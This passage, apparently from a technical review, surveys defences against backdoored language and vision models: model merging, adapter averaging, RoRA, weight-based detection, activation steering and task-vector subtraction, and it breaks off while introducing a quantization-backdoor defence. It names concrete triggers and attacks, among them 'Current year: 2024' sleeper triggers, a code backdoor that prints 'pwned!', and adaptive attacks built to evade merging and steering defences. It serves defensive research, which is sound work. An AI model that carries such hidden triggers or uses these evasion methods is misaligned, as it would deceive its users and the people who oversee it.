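If W̃ is the suspect model and t is the weight on the clean one, a linear merge gives

t(W₀ + BA) + (1 − t)W̃ = W₀ + tBA + (1 − t)(W̃ − W₀)

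The merge multiplies everything the outside firm changed, including the backdoor, by 1 − t. By default, Chen and colleagues use spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. If φ is the angle between their weights, SLERP multiplies the clean model by sin(tφ)/sin φ and the suspect one by sin((1 − t)φ)/sin φ. The angle is usually small for two models fine-tuned from the same base, because the pretrained weights make up most of both. At 0.1 radians and t = 1/2, both factors are 0.5006, compared with 0.5 in a linear merge. SLERP should therefore give almost the same model as a linear merge at the same t.

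The group tested five language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters: GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama, Llama-2 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Five of the eight attacks target classification. CBA's backdoor activates only when the two trigger words, "instantly" and "frankly", appear together. BadEdit, ROME and MEMIT edit a few weight matrices to associate a rare token with a label, and LWP poisons the early layers, which fine-tuning tends to change least. Across all five models and two datasets, the highest ASR after the full defence was 8.9%.

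The table shows Llama-2 on Emotion, a set of Twitter messages labelled with six emotions. Each cell gives the ASR and then clean accuracy.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean data | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 100% / 91.3% | 100% / 93.1% | 3.1% / 93.0% |
| BadEdit | 100% / 73.5% | 8.7% / 94.4% | 5.2% / 84.3% |
| ROME | 99.0% / 70.9% | 5.2% / 91.6% | 3.6% / 83.4% |
| MEMIT | 100% / 76.0% | 3.8% / 93.9% | 4.2% / 82.4% |
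| LWP | 76.1% / 87.4% | 0.3% / 94.2% | 2.0% / 92.7% |

Lethe was far better against CBA, which fine-tuning didn't weaken at all. Against the other four attacks, fine-tuning reduced ASR to similarly low levels and left accuracy up to 11.5 percentage points higher. The direct edits had already damaged ordinary accuracy. A merge keeps part of the damaged weights, whereas fine-tuning can keep correcting them. Fine-tuning was much slower, taking 227 minutes for CBA compared with 34 for Lethe.

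The defender could also use the clean partner on its own, as they could in Arora and colleagues' merges with a known clean model. Comparing the clean partner with the merged model would show how much the merge gained from the suspect model's training on the full dataset.

### How much of the repair comes from merging

The hardest chat attack to defend against was DTBA, which makes a model give harmful answers when certain scenarios come up over several turns of a conversation. GPT-4o judged whether answers to triggered prompts were harmful and whether answers to ordinary prompts were good. The table gives the ASR, then the share of good answers.

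| Model | No defence | Merging only | Definitions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 65% / 71% | 11% / 72% | 59% / 73% | 9.5% / 73% |
| GPT-J | 71% / 87% | 5% / 90% | 63% / 88% | 3% / 93% |
| Llama | 54% / 83% | 10% / 90% | 51% / 79% | 10.5% / 90% |
| Llama-2 | 38% / 95% | 9% / 93% | 36% / 95% | 8% / 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% / 74% | 17% / 86% | 65% / 80% | 16% / 85% |

Merging accounted for nearly all of the reduction in ASR. Adding definitions to the merged model lowered the ASR by at most two points, and raised it slightly for Llama. A clean model might also answer some of these harmful requests.

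The definitions helped more in some classification tests. For CBA on Emotion, they lowered the merged Llama-2's ASR from 12.9% to 3.1%. But they could also make ordinary answers worse. AutoPoison, which poisons instruction data, had an ASR of only 5% on DeepSeek-R1. Merging alone reduced it to zero and kept 92% of ordinary answers good, but adding definitions lowered that share to 79%.

In a code-writing test, the VPI attack made models insert a line that prints "pwned!". The full defence reduced its ASR from 43% to zero on Llama and from 29% to 4% on Llama-2. Of the 164 ordinary programming problems, Llama solved 12 both before and after the repair, while Llama-2 solved 21 before and 19 after. Because the models solved so few problems even before the repair, the test would hardly detect a loss of programming ability.

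The choice of merging method mattered most for DTBA on Llama-2. With TIES, the attack's ASR was 36.5%, almost the same as the 38% without a defence. This fits the earlier finding that TIES can preserve a backdoor present in only one of two models. The ASR was 10.5% with a linear merge and 2.5% with "passthrough", which takes whole layers from one model or the other. With SLERP it was 17% in this comparison but 8% in the main results, so small differences between the methods may not be meaningful.

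Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects the merge. The attacker trains a clean model and subtracts it from the backdoored one, hoping to cancel out the model that the defender will add. This weakened the defence but did not defeat it. For CBA on Emotion, the ASR after the full defence was 8.6% to 15.3% across the five models, compared with 1.2% to 8.9% for the ordinary attack.

### Merging two backdoored judges

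*BadJudge* averaged the weights of two poisoned judge models, and the merged judge no longer gave top scores to triggered answers when it graded one answer at a time. The researchers favoured merging partly because a judge has to treat all answers fairly, so it cannot discard or rewrite suspicious ones. ONION, a defence that looks for out-of-place words, flagged 94% of answers with a rare-word trigger but also 83% of answers without one.

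Merging worked much less well for a judge model that picks the better of two answers. In the strongest attack, where the attacker chooses which training examples to poison and changes their labels, the poisoned judge picked the attacker's answer 95.0% of the time. Merging reduced this to 58.8%, still well above the clean judge's 22.5%. The merged judge also agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 56.2% of ordinary comparisons, while the clean judge agreed on 78.8%.

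In the weakest attack, where the attacker could not change labels, merging raised the attacker's win rate from 31.2% to 46.2%. That is a difference of 12 answers out of 80, so chance may explain some of it.

The gap between the two kinds of judge may be partly due to the number of verdicts each can give. A clean judge gave the attacker's answers a mean score of about 1.5 out of 5, so a weakened backdoor would have to raise the score by about 3.5 points on average to reach 5. When a judge compares two answers, a much smaller effect can change which one wins.

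### Averaging adapters is not the same as averaging models

Suppose a defender wants to average a suspect adapter with a clean one. An adapter changes a weight matrix by the product BA, so the average of two adapted models uses the average of the products:

½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)

Averaging the matrices B and A separately gives something else:

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

Suppose every matrix is a single number, with B₁ = A₁ = 1 and B₂ = A₂ = −1. Both adapters have the product 1, so they make the same change to the base model, and the average of their products is also 1. But the Bs average to 0 and so do the As, so averaging the factors separately gives a product of 0 and removes the change that both adapters make.

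This happens because many pairs of matrices have the same product. For any invertible matrix G (−1 in the example), replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves BA unchanged, just as reordering neurons leaves a network's function unchanged.

Researchers have studied the problem mainly in federated learning, where several parties train adapters on private data and a server combines them. *PreLort* (2026) traces the error to mixed products such as B₁A₂. In a mixed product, as *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) points out, B and A come from training on different data, so the product doesn't correspond to anything that either party learned. For two adapters, the average of the products exceeds the product of the averages by exactly

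¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

The two methods therefore agree whenever the adapters share A or B. Rotating the matrices into better alignment can also reduce the error, but *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) notes that averaging the aligned matrices does not generally give the exact result.

Averaging the LoRA factors separately can make a repair look stronger than it is. It keeps only a quarter of the suspect adapter's product, compared with half when the products are averaged, so the ASR may fall further. But it also shrinks the clean adapter's product to a quarter, and the products that mix the two adapters' factors may interfere with the task, so a low ASR could simply reflect a damaged adapter.

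The average of the products from N adapters of rank r can have rank up to Nr, which is too high to store in one adapter of the original size. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) averages the A and B matrices separately, then adds the difference between the exact average and the product of the averaged matrices to the frozen base weights. With two adapters, a defender who can't change the base weights could place B₁/2 and B₂/2 side by side and stack A₁ on top of A₂, which gives the exact average as a single adapter of rank 2r.

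Lethe avoids mixed products by adding its clean adapter to the base model before merging, so it combines full weights. BadJudge fully fine-tunes its judges, so its merge also averages full weights.

### When the backdoor is in the base model

LoRA fine-tuning on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor already in the pretrained weights. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) poisoned BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA models and then fine-tuned them on clean data for other, similar tasks. The table gives the ASR on the SST-2 film reviews for two triggers, the rare word "mn" (BadNet) and an inserted sentence (InSent). The last column gives the results for RoRA, their modified form of LoRA.

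| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BadNet | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% |
| BERT, InSent | 68.2% | 100% | 10.5% |
| RoBERTa, BadNet | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa, InSent | 9.4% | 87.1% | 17.1% |
| LLaMA, BadNet | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA, InSent | 14.2% | 100% | 11.9% |

Ordinary LoRA barely weakened most of these backdoors. Full fine-tuning did better on SST-2, but on CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, the ASR was still at least 98% in all six cases.

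Researchers have often blamed the low rank of LoRA's update, but Luong and Chen point to its strength and direction, which they measure with singular values. The largest singular value of a matrix is the maximum factor by which the matrix can stretch an input vector. In their models, this value was far smaller for the LoRA update ΔW than for the pretrained weights W_pre. The poisoned models could already do much of the new task before fine-tuning (the BERT model scored 76% on SST-2), so the adapter had less to learn.

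They analyse a linear classifier with weights W_pre + sΔW, where s sets the strength of the update. Let σ_pre and σ_Δ be the largest singular values of W_pre and ΔW. Three other numbers describe direction:

- ρ_bd measures how strongly W_pre favours the attacker's class on a triggered input, relative to σ_pre.
- ρ_cl measures how strongly ΔW favours the true class on a clean input, relative to σ_Δ.
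- ρ_tr limits how far the trigger can change the effect of ΔW.

If ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr, the true class beats the attacker's class once s exceeds

s* = ρ_bd/(ρ_cl − ρ_tr) · σ_pre/σ_Δ

With ρ_bd = 0.5, ρ_cl = 0.6, ρ_tr = 0.1 and pretrained weights 20 times as strong as the update, s* is 20. If the trigger affects the update more, so that ρ_tr = 0.35, s* doubles to 40.

The proposition needs a small correction. Luong and Chen assume that the backdoor's strength is at least ρ_bd, but the update is guaranteed to overcome the backdoor only if that strength is at most ρ_bd. The formula works if ρ_bd is the exact strength. The update strength it gives is sufficient, but a weaker update may sometimes be enough.

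An experiment on LLaMA with the BadNet trigger supports the idea of a threshold. Scaling up an ordinary LoRA update after training left the ASR near its maximum at first, then reduced it sharply. Very strong scaling, such as s = 128, also reduced clean accuracy, so a defender cannot simply scale up an ordinary adapter.

During training, RoRA randomly drops 10% of the pretrained weights, which forces the adapter to learn more of the clean task itself. It also adds a penalty meant to keep the update away from the pretrained model's singular directions. After training, it scales each layer's update so that the update's largest singular value matches the pretrained layer's.

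The penalty is ‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖², where the columns of U and V are the pretrained layer's singular vectors. If U and V contain all the singular vectors of a square matrix, this equals ‖B‖² + ‖A‖², which limits the size of B and A but not their direction. The penalty has to use only some of the vectors to steer the update away from particular directions.

RoRA was much less reliable on CoLA, where InSent's ASR was still 60.1% on BERT and 74.9% on RoBERTa. RoRA can also be sensitive to its settings. When Luong and Chen dropped 5% of LLaMA's weights instead of 10%, BadNet's ASR on SST-2 rose from 2.3% to 54.1%.

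A poisoned base model would undermine Lethe too. The clean model that it merges in is the base model plus a LoRA adapter, so it would probably keep the backdoor. Merging two models that share a backdoor does not dilute it.

### Finding a suspect adapter from its singular values

Singular values can also help a defender decide which adapters need attention. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer, including the largest singular value and how concentrated the values are. A simple classifier then used these 20 numbers to label each adapter benign or poisoned.

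The classifier labelled all 100 test adapters correctly for each of three model families, without running the language models. However, the poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as those in its training set, and the attackers were not trying to evade it. The result does not show that the method would recognise a new kind of backdoor.

### Steering a model away from harmful answers

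*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) deals with a suspect adapter by altering the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model runs, and leaves the weights of both the adapter and the base model unchanged. This is not strictly a weight-space repair, but it suits a defender who trusts the base model and has to keep it frozen.

The defender runs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless prompts through the base model, with and without the adapter. In each layer, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless prompts gives a "refusal direction". The defender scales both directions to length 1, giving b for the base model and c for the model with the adapter. The part of c at right angles to b is

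o = c − (c · b)b

The defender scales o to length 1 as well, then adds 1.1b + 0.6o to the activations in each of the last eight layers whenever the model generates text. Preparing these vectors took about 15 seconds.

Huo and colleagues describe this as realigning the adapter with the base, and they did find that refusal directions moved further from the base model's with five backdoored adapters than with a clean one. But the patch adds the same vector on harmful and harmless prompts, so it does not change the difference between the average activations on the two in that layer. The patch seems instead to push all activations towards those of a base model reading a harmful request, which makes a refusal more likely.

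The group trained adapters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 5% of the data poisoned. All five attacks make the model comply with harmful requests. BadNets uses the word "BadMagic" as its trigger, VPI uses the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", and Sleeper uses "Current year: 2024". CTBA needs all three triggers together, while MTBA needs any one of them. The table gives the average ASR over the five attacks, then accuracy on GSM8K.

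| Base model | No defence | Fine-tuning | LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% / 72.3% | 78.4% / 69.4% | 39.0% / 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% / 70.6% | 72.7% / 69.5% | 40.2% / 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% / 59.7% | 78.6% / 58.9% | 50.1% / 57.4% |

LoRA-Patch did much better than fine-tuning, pruning and CROW (a defence that trains for smoother changes between layers), none of which brought the average ASR below 71%. The patched models still complied with 39% to 50% of triggered harmful requests. On Llama-3, the ASR fell to 22.2% for BadNets but only to 55.5% for VPI.

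Results were weaker when the adapters were trained on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The average ASR fell from 73.5% to 42.0% on Llama-3, but only from 78.6% to 71.1% on Mistral.

The choice of layers strongly affected the results. With BadNets on Llama-3, steering the last four layers instead of the last eight left the ASR at 63.6%. Steering layers 8 to 15 reduced both the ASR and GSM8K accuracy to zero. Steering the first eight layers also reduced accuracy to zero but raised the ASR to 100%, probably because the scoring counted nonsense as compliance. Stronger steering of the last eight layers reduced the ASR to 10.1% but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 66.3%.

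The harmless prompts did not have to match the adapter's task, so a defender may be able to use the method without any data for that task. On Llama-3, replacing the GSM8K problems with general instructions lowered the ASR for all five attacks, with little change in accuracy. For VPI, the ASR fell from 55.5% to 34.3%.

Measuring accuracy on mathematics or multiple-choice questions would not show whether a patched model had started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about the safe dose of a medicine. There is also little reason to expect that pushing the model towards refusal would stop a backdoor that inserts a brand name or a faulty line of code, since neither output depends on answering a harmful request.

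An attacker can also train an adapter to keep its refusal directions close to the base model's. On Llama-3, the patch reduced the ASR of these adapters by an average of 21.5% of its starting value, compared with 55.6% for ordinary backdoored adapters. For BadNets, the ASR after patching was 60.6% with these adapters, up from 21.2% with ordinary ones.

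## Estimating a backdoor direction and subtracting it

Merging dilutes a backdoor with the weights of other models. A defender who knew the backdoor vector could instead subtract it and recover the clean model exactly:

θ_backdoored − (θ_backdoored − θ_clean) = θ_clean

This holds for any two sets of weights, so it provides no information about backdoors. Without θ_clean, the defender has to estimate the vector from something else, such as images with a known trigger, a reconstructed trigger, or a different backdoor that the defender plants in another model.

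### What an error in the direction costs

Suppose weight space has only two dimensions, one that affects the task and one that affects the backdoor. Measured from the pretrained weights, the clean model is at (4, 0) and the backdoored model at (4, 3), so the backdoor vector is (0, 3).

Suppose fine-tuning moves a model from (0, 0) to (4, 3), where the first coordinate is the change that taught it the task and the second is the backdoor. The defender estimates the backdoor direction as the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), which is about 37 degrees away from the true direction, (0, 1). Subtracting 3 units of the estimate moves the model to (2.2, 0.6), which leaves a fifth of the backdoor and removes 45% of the task change. To remove the whole backdoor, the defender has to subtract 3.75 units, which moves the model to (1.75, 0) and leaves less than half of the task change.

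If the backdoor vector has length β and the estimated direction is off by an angle φ, subtracting enough of the estimate to remove the whole backdoor vector also moves the weights by β tan φ at right angles to that vector. At 45 degrees, this unwanted move is as long as the backdoor vector.

A real network has millions of dimensions, and many errors in the estimated backdoor direction hardly affect the task, like the random vector that Ilharco and colleagues subtracted from GPT-2. An error does harm when it overlaps with weight changes that the task needs. As with averaging, the defender may not have to remove the whole backdoor.

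### Weight disentanglement

Subtraction would be safe if the backdoor vector affected only triggered inputs. Weight disentanglement is a formal version of this condition. Let τ_c be a vector for clean behaviour and τ_t one for triggered behaviour, with scaling factors α_c and α_t. The two are disentangled if the combined model f(x; θ_pre + α_c τ_c + α_t τ_t) gives the same output as

- f(x; θ_pre + α_c τ_c) when x is a clean input, and
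- f(x; θ_pre + α_t τ_t) when x is a triggered input.

Setting α_t to zero then removes the backdoor without affecting clean inputs. But if the condition held exactly, the repaired model would process triggered inputs as the pretrained model does, without the benefit of fine-tuning.

The disentanglement error measures how far a model is from this ideal. It is the share of clean inputs on which the combined model predicts a different class from the model with only τ_c, plus the share of triggered inputs on which it predicts a different class from the model with only τ_t.

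In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) measured this error for backdoored CLIP image encoders. They estimated a trigger vector and scaled it until subtracting it reduced the ASR to zero. They then defined the clean vector as the rest of the change in weights since pretraining. The error was low over a wide range of scaling factors, so they concluded that clean and triggered behaviour correspond to distinct directions in weight space.

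The test is partly circular. At full strength, adding both vectors to the pretrained model gives the backdoored model by definition, and adding only the clean vector gives the repaired model. The clean part of the error therefore counts only the clean predictions that the repair changed. The triggered part is more informative because it tests whether the trigger vector alone can backdoor the pretrained model. A more independent test would use the task vector of a model trained without poisoned data as the clean vector.

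### Training on the trigger to find its vector

The group's repair method, Trigger removal by Backdoor ARithmetic (TBAR), begins by training the model further on the backdoor:

1. Collect a small "forget set" of images that all carry the trigger and the attacker's label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on this set.
3. Subtract the backdoored weights from the copy's weights to get the estimated trigger vector, τ̂_t.
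4. Compute θ_backdoored − ατ̂_t, using a validation set to choose α.

The forget set doesn't train the copy to tell ordinary images apart any better, so most of the change should concern the trigger. When Abdelraheem and colleagues mixed clean images into the set, the trade-off between ASR and clean accuracy worsened. We would expect this from the two-dimensional example, since clean images add part of the task direction to the estimate.

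This form of the method requires the real trigger and the attacker's label. The main tests used a CLIP vision transformer, ViT-B/32, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, ImageNet or the scene photographs of SUN397, with 3% of the training data poisoned. With a forget set of 2,000 images, TBAR reduced the ASR of BadNets, Blended and WaNet from more than 91% to at most 2%. Clean accuracy fell by 1 to 4 percentage points. In the WaNet tests, changing α by 10% in either direction made almost no difference.

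Clean accuracy sometimes fell more on other architectures. For BadNets on SUN397 with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, it fell from 77.0% to 67.5%, and the ASR was still 5.1%.

A trigger vector can also work on a model trained on other data. Subtracting vectors estimated from backdoored ImageNet models from CIFAR-100 and SUN397 models with the same triggers reduced the ASR to at most 0.5% on CIFAR-100 and 5.1% on SUN397. The SUN397 attack used a different target label, "river" instead of "orange", so the vectors seem to capture how a model responds to the trigger as well as the label it outputs. However, clean accuracy sometimes fell substantially, as with Blended on SUN397, where it dropped from 74.8% to 62.9%.

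A defender who knows the trigger could instead fine-tune on correctly labelled triggered images, as Min and colleagues do in exact purification. Abdelraheem and colleagues did not compare TBAR with exact purification, so their results do not show that subtraction is the better way to use a known trigger.

### When the defender has to reconstruct the trigger

For a larger test, the group fine-tuned the whole CLIP model on 500,000 captioned images, 1,500 of them poisoned, so that it associated the trigger with the word "banana". A defender who does not know the trigger pairs TBAR with DECREE, which searches for the smallest pattern that makes a model produce similar features for any image. The defender adds this pattern to clean images, notes which class the backdoored model predicts, and builds a forget set from the pattern and that class.

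The reconstructed pattern differs from the real trigger, so its ASR may reach zero while the real trigger still works. The group found that the real trigger's ASR kept falling as they increased α further. They therefore use a stopping rule that doesn't require the real trigger. The defender continues for about ten more steps after the reconstructed trigger stops working, but stops earlier if clean accuracy falls below a limit, which they set at 90% of its starting value.

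The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet and then attack success rate (ASR) for ViT-B/32. CleanCLIP fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs. Gradient ascent trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set.

| Method | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.7% / 84.5% | 61.4% / 99.7% | 61.3% / 93.1% |
| CleanCLIP | 51.4% / 4.1% | 51.0% / 0.1% | 51.1% / 0.0% |
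| Gradient ascent, real trigger | 59.9% / 8.0% | 59.9% / 0.0% | 58.7% / 0.0% |
| TBAR, real trigger | 59.3% / 0.4% | 60.5% / 0.1% | 60.1% / 0.1% |
| Gradient ascent, reconstructed trigger | 60.4% / 8.3% | 56.9% / 76.4% | 60.2% / 35.7% |
| TBAR, reconstructed trigger | 60.3% / 0.3% | 55.6% / 0.9% | 56.9% / 0.6% |

With the real trigger, gradient ascent was nearly as good as TBAR, but running it for more than one or two epochs often reduced accuracy sharply. With a reconstructed trigger, only TBAR removed all three backdoors. Its poorer estimate of the backdoor direction reduced clean accuracy by 5.8 points for Blended and 4.5 for WaNet, compared with about 1 point for each with the real trigger.

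Subtraction also preserved abilities that fine-tuning damaged. After the Blended attack, the model scored 64.7% on CIFAR-100, a dataset not used in the repair. Fine-tuning with CleanCLIP lowered this to 52.3%, while subtraction with TBAR, using the real trigger, gave 64.9%.

On the larger ViT-L/14, TBAR with reconstructed triggers reduced clean accuracy by only about 1 point but left BadNets with an ASR of 15.3%. There is no reconstructed-trigger result for BadCLIP, which uses a patch optimised for CLIP, because DECREE does not detect that backdoor. With the real trigger, TBAR reduced BadCLIP's ASR on ViT-L/14 from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while CleanCLIP reduced it only to 73.6%. Subtraction can therefore counter BadCLIP, but a defender without the trigger cannot estimate the vector to subtract.

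Reconstruction can also find the wrong target. For SIG, the wave pattern, the reconstructed trigger made the backdoored model predict "television", but it had the same effect on an untampered CLIP. The group found the real target, "banana", by checking which class's scores differed most between the two models. TBAR then reduced the ASR from 99.0% to 5.4%. Comparing the two models requires the original CLIP, which was more accurate on ImageNet (63.3%) than any repaired version.

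### Borrowing another backdoor's vector

*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) tests whether subtracting one backdoor's vector can weaken another backdoor, without reconstructing the trigger. The paper starts with addition. Adding one backdoor's vector to a CLIP model that already had a different backdoor often raised the existing backdoor's attack success rate, an effect the paper calls backdoor transfer.

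Transfer was strong between attacks that differed only in random seed or patch position, and weaker between attacks with different target classes or tasks. It could also be asymmetric. Adding a BadNets vector strengthened BadMerging, which Zhang and colleagues designed to survive merging, but adding a BadMerging vector did not strengthen BadNets. Vectors for smaller patches also strengthened backdoors with larger patches more than vectors for larger patches strengthened backdoors with smaller ones.

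The BadNets trigger is a fixed patch that has no particular effect on the model before poisoning. In BadMerging, the attacker optimises the patch against the pretrained model, so it pushes images towards the target class even before poisoning. Pawlak and colleagues call such a patch an inherent trigger. Because these triggers exploit weaknesses of the same pretrained model, their backdoor vectors tend to be similar.

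Injection Backdoor Vector Subtraction (IBVS) is a defence based on transfer. The defender chooses a simple trigger, such as a white square, and trains two models on any dataset, one with that backdoor and one without it. The difference between their weights is a backdoor vector, which the defender subtracts from a merged model that may contain an unknown backdoor.

The group tested IBVS on merges of one backdoored ViT-B/32 model with nine clean ones, all trained for the same task. Subtracting the white-square vector at a strength of 0.3 lowered BadMerging's ASR from 27.3% to 20.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.0% to 66.8% on ImageNet100. Clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. At a strength of 0.5, the ASRs fell to 11.1% and 50.7%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for the ImageNet100 result at 0.5.

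These repairs are partial, as the geometry would suggest. The average cosine similarity between BadMerging and BadNets vectors was 0.50 on CIFAR-100 and 0.67 on ImageNet100, or angles of about 60 and 48 degrees. In the two-dimensional picture, removing all of a backdoor with estimates this poor would also move the weights perpendicular to the backdoor direction, by 1.7 times the backdoor's length on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 times on ImageNet100.

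Even this similarity may overstate how much the backdoors have in common. Suppose a researcher measures two backdoor vectors against the same clean model, and the three models are about equally far apart. The models form a roughly equilateral triangle, and the vectors are two of its sides. These sides meet at about 60 degrees, so the vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 even if the backdoors are unrelated. Measuring each vector against a different clean model would avoid the problem.

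### Is the defence free of assumptions?

IBVS needs no information about the attacker's data, trigger or target class, but it works only if the unknown backdoor's vector overlaps with that of the white square. This is an assumption about the attack, although Pawlak and colleagues call IBVS an "assumption-free defense" in their abstract. Their transfer experiments suggest that the overlap is weakest when the target class or task differs, which a defender who knows neither cannot rule out.

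The evidence that IBVS transfers to unknown attacks comes mainly from BadMerging. In the same ten-model merges, ordinary BadNets backdoors had ASRs of only 0.2% to 0.3% without any defence, so IBVS had nothing to remove. On ViT-L/14, merging alone reduced BadMerging's ASR to 0.3% or less. IBVS did little against an attack that merges several backdoor vectors into one. With three vectors, subtraction lowered the ASR on ImageNet100 only from 99.7% to 96.4%.

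The defender also needs the same pretrained model as the attacker, enough computing power to train two models, and a way to choose the subtraction strength without knowing the ASR. An appendix describes IBVS as a simple baseline with minimal assumptions, which is a better description than the one in the abstract.

### Cross-task linearity and an added vector

A defender can also add a task vector that opposes the backdoor. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) train such an "anti-backdoor" task vector in *From Parameters to Feature Space*. Their method, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), connects task arithmetic with the low-loss paths used in mode connectivity repair.

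The connection is cross-task linearity. Whereas linear mode connectivity concerns only the loss on the straight line between two models, cross-task linearity also describes the features on that line. If θ_i and θ_j come from the same pretrained model, then at each layer ℓ

f_ℓ((1 − α)θ_i + αθ_j) ≈ (1 − α)f_ℓ(θ_i) + αf_ℓ(θ_j)

Each point on the line is also a merged model, because it equals the pretrained weights plus 1 − α times one task vector and α times the other. A defender who keeps the backdoored model fixed at one end and trains the model at the other end can therefore control how the merged models in between behave. In mode connectivity repair, the defender instead keeps both ends fixed and trains the bend in the path between them.

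Suppose that, on a triggered image, the backdoored model scores the attacker's class 4 points above the true class, while the anti-backdoor model scores the true class 10 points above the attacker's. CLIP's final classifier is linear, so if the features mix linearly, the scores do too. In that case, the true class overtakes the attacker's class at about α = 0.29 and leads by 3 points at α = 0.5.

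Zhu and colleagues prove that the error in the approximation is at most

½ α(1 − α) λ_max ‖δ‖²

δ is the difference between the two models' weights, and λ_max is an upper bound on the output's curvature along the line between them. The resulting bound is largest at the midpoint and grows with the square of the distance between the models. At α = 0.9, it is 36% of its midpoint value.

### How the anti-backdoor vector learns without the trigger

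The defender in LFPM has 10,000 ImageNet images but no trigger, so they first look for a substitute. The method splits the model's 512-dimensional features into a 16-dimensional part that should be useless for recognising the true class and a remainder that should be enough to recognise it. The defender then learns a visual prompt, an addition to the input that strongly changes the 16-dimensional part in the backdoored merged model. The prompt should also leave the remaining features unchanged in the pretrained model.

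A lemma in the paper supports this split by showing that a change in features does not affect the class scores if it is orthogonal to the classifier's weights. But a trigger has to change the scores to change the prediction, so in the backdoored model at least part of its effect on the features must lie along those weights. Only experiments can show how well the prompt imitates that effect.

Next, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the pretrained model on clean and prompted images, all correctly labeled. The defender then continues training on a mixture of the copy's features and the backdoored model's, with a mixing weight α between 0.9 and 1. At each step, the defender looks for the small change to the prompt that raises the loss most, then updates the copy to lower that loss. Finally, the defender merges the copy with the backdoored model.

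### LFPM compared with direct subtraction

Zhu and colleagues merged six CLIP models trained for different tasks. The backdoored model was trained for CIFAR-100, and the attacker's trigger targeted another model's task, classifying cars. The table gives average clean accuracy over the six tasks, then the ASR on cars. LoBAM is an attack that trains the backdoor with LoRA and then amplifies it. SAM and PAM are training methods that seek flatter regions of the loss. Min and colleagues designed PAM as a repair that moves farther from the backdoored network.

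| Method | BadMerging, ViT-B/32 | LoBAM, ViT-B/32 | BadMerging, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% / 98.4% | 58.4% / 86.1% | 65.0% / 85.0% |
| IBVS | 42.9% / 64.2% | 38.8% / 8.6% | 58.7% / 90.3% |
| SAM | 40.6% / 10.0% | 53.7% / 3.2% | 51.7% / 1.7% |
| PAM | 46.7% / 4.4% | 52.2% / 3.1% | 56.6% / 23.6% |
| LFPM | 58.7% / 0.5% | 54.5% / 3.8% | 61.9% / 0.9% |

Direct subtraction with IBVS had a much worse trade-off than LFPM in all three settings. On ViT-L/14, subtracting the white-square vector raised the ASR from 85.0% to 90.3%. The large accuracy losses on ViT-B/32 are partly due to the strength of the subtraction. Zhu and colleagues set the strength to 2.0 after tuning, while Pawlak and colleagues used at most 0.5 and lost less than a point of accuracy. A weaker subtraction would have kept more accuracy but probably left more of the backdoor.

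On ViT-B/32, BadMerging's trigger worked on 79.3% of car images even in a separately trained clean model, because the attacker had optimised it against the pretrained weights. LFPM's ASR of 0.5% therefore shows that it also removed a weakness the clean model has. ViT-L/14 is a better test of removing an implanted backdoor, because the trigger worked on only 0.4% of images in the clean model. There, LFPM brought the ASR to within half a point of the clean model's and lost 3 points of accuracy.

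When a merge included two backdoored models, LFPM lowered the average ASR over both targets from 91.9% to 5.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 69.0% to 67.7%. LFPM took about 19 minutes, whereas IBVS took 3.7 hours because the defender had to train both a backdoored and a clean model.

SAM and PAM used the prompts from LFPM's opening stage, and their low ASRs in most settings suggest that training on those prompts accounts for much of the reduction in ASR. Training along the path matters too. In a separate comparison, removing the parts of the method that average the loss along the path and use gradients from the backdoored model raised the ASR from 1.1% to 39.9%, although it also raised clean accuracy from 58.7% to 61.6%.

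The role of cross-task linearity is less certain. Before the training along the path, features mixed almost linearly all the way between the two models. After it, they did so only for α between about 0.6 and 1, but Zhu and colleagues used α = 0.5 for the BadMerging repairs. The theory therefore does not fully explain why those repaired models work, although the measured ASRs do not depend on it.

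### Backdoors that appear after quantization

In one kind of attack, the defender can compute the harmful change directly. The attacker trains a model whose backdoor is inactive at full precision and appears only after quantization, which stores the network's weights with fewer bits by rounding each one to a nearby level.

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, treat the shift caused by rounding as a malicious task vector. If W is the original model and Q(W) the quantized one, the shift is δ = Q(W) − W. Their method, QVec, subtracts some of this shift and then quantizes the result:

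W′ = W − αδ, followed by Q(W′)

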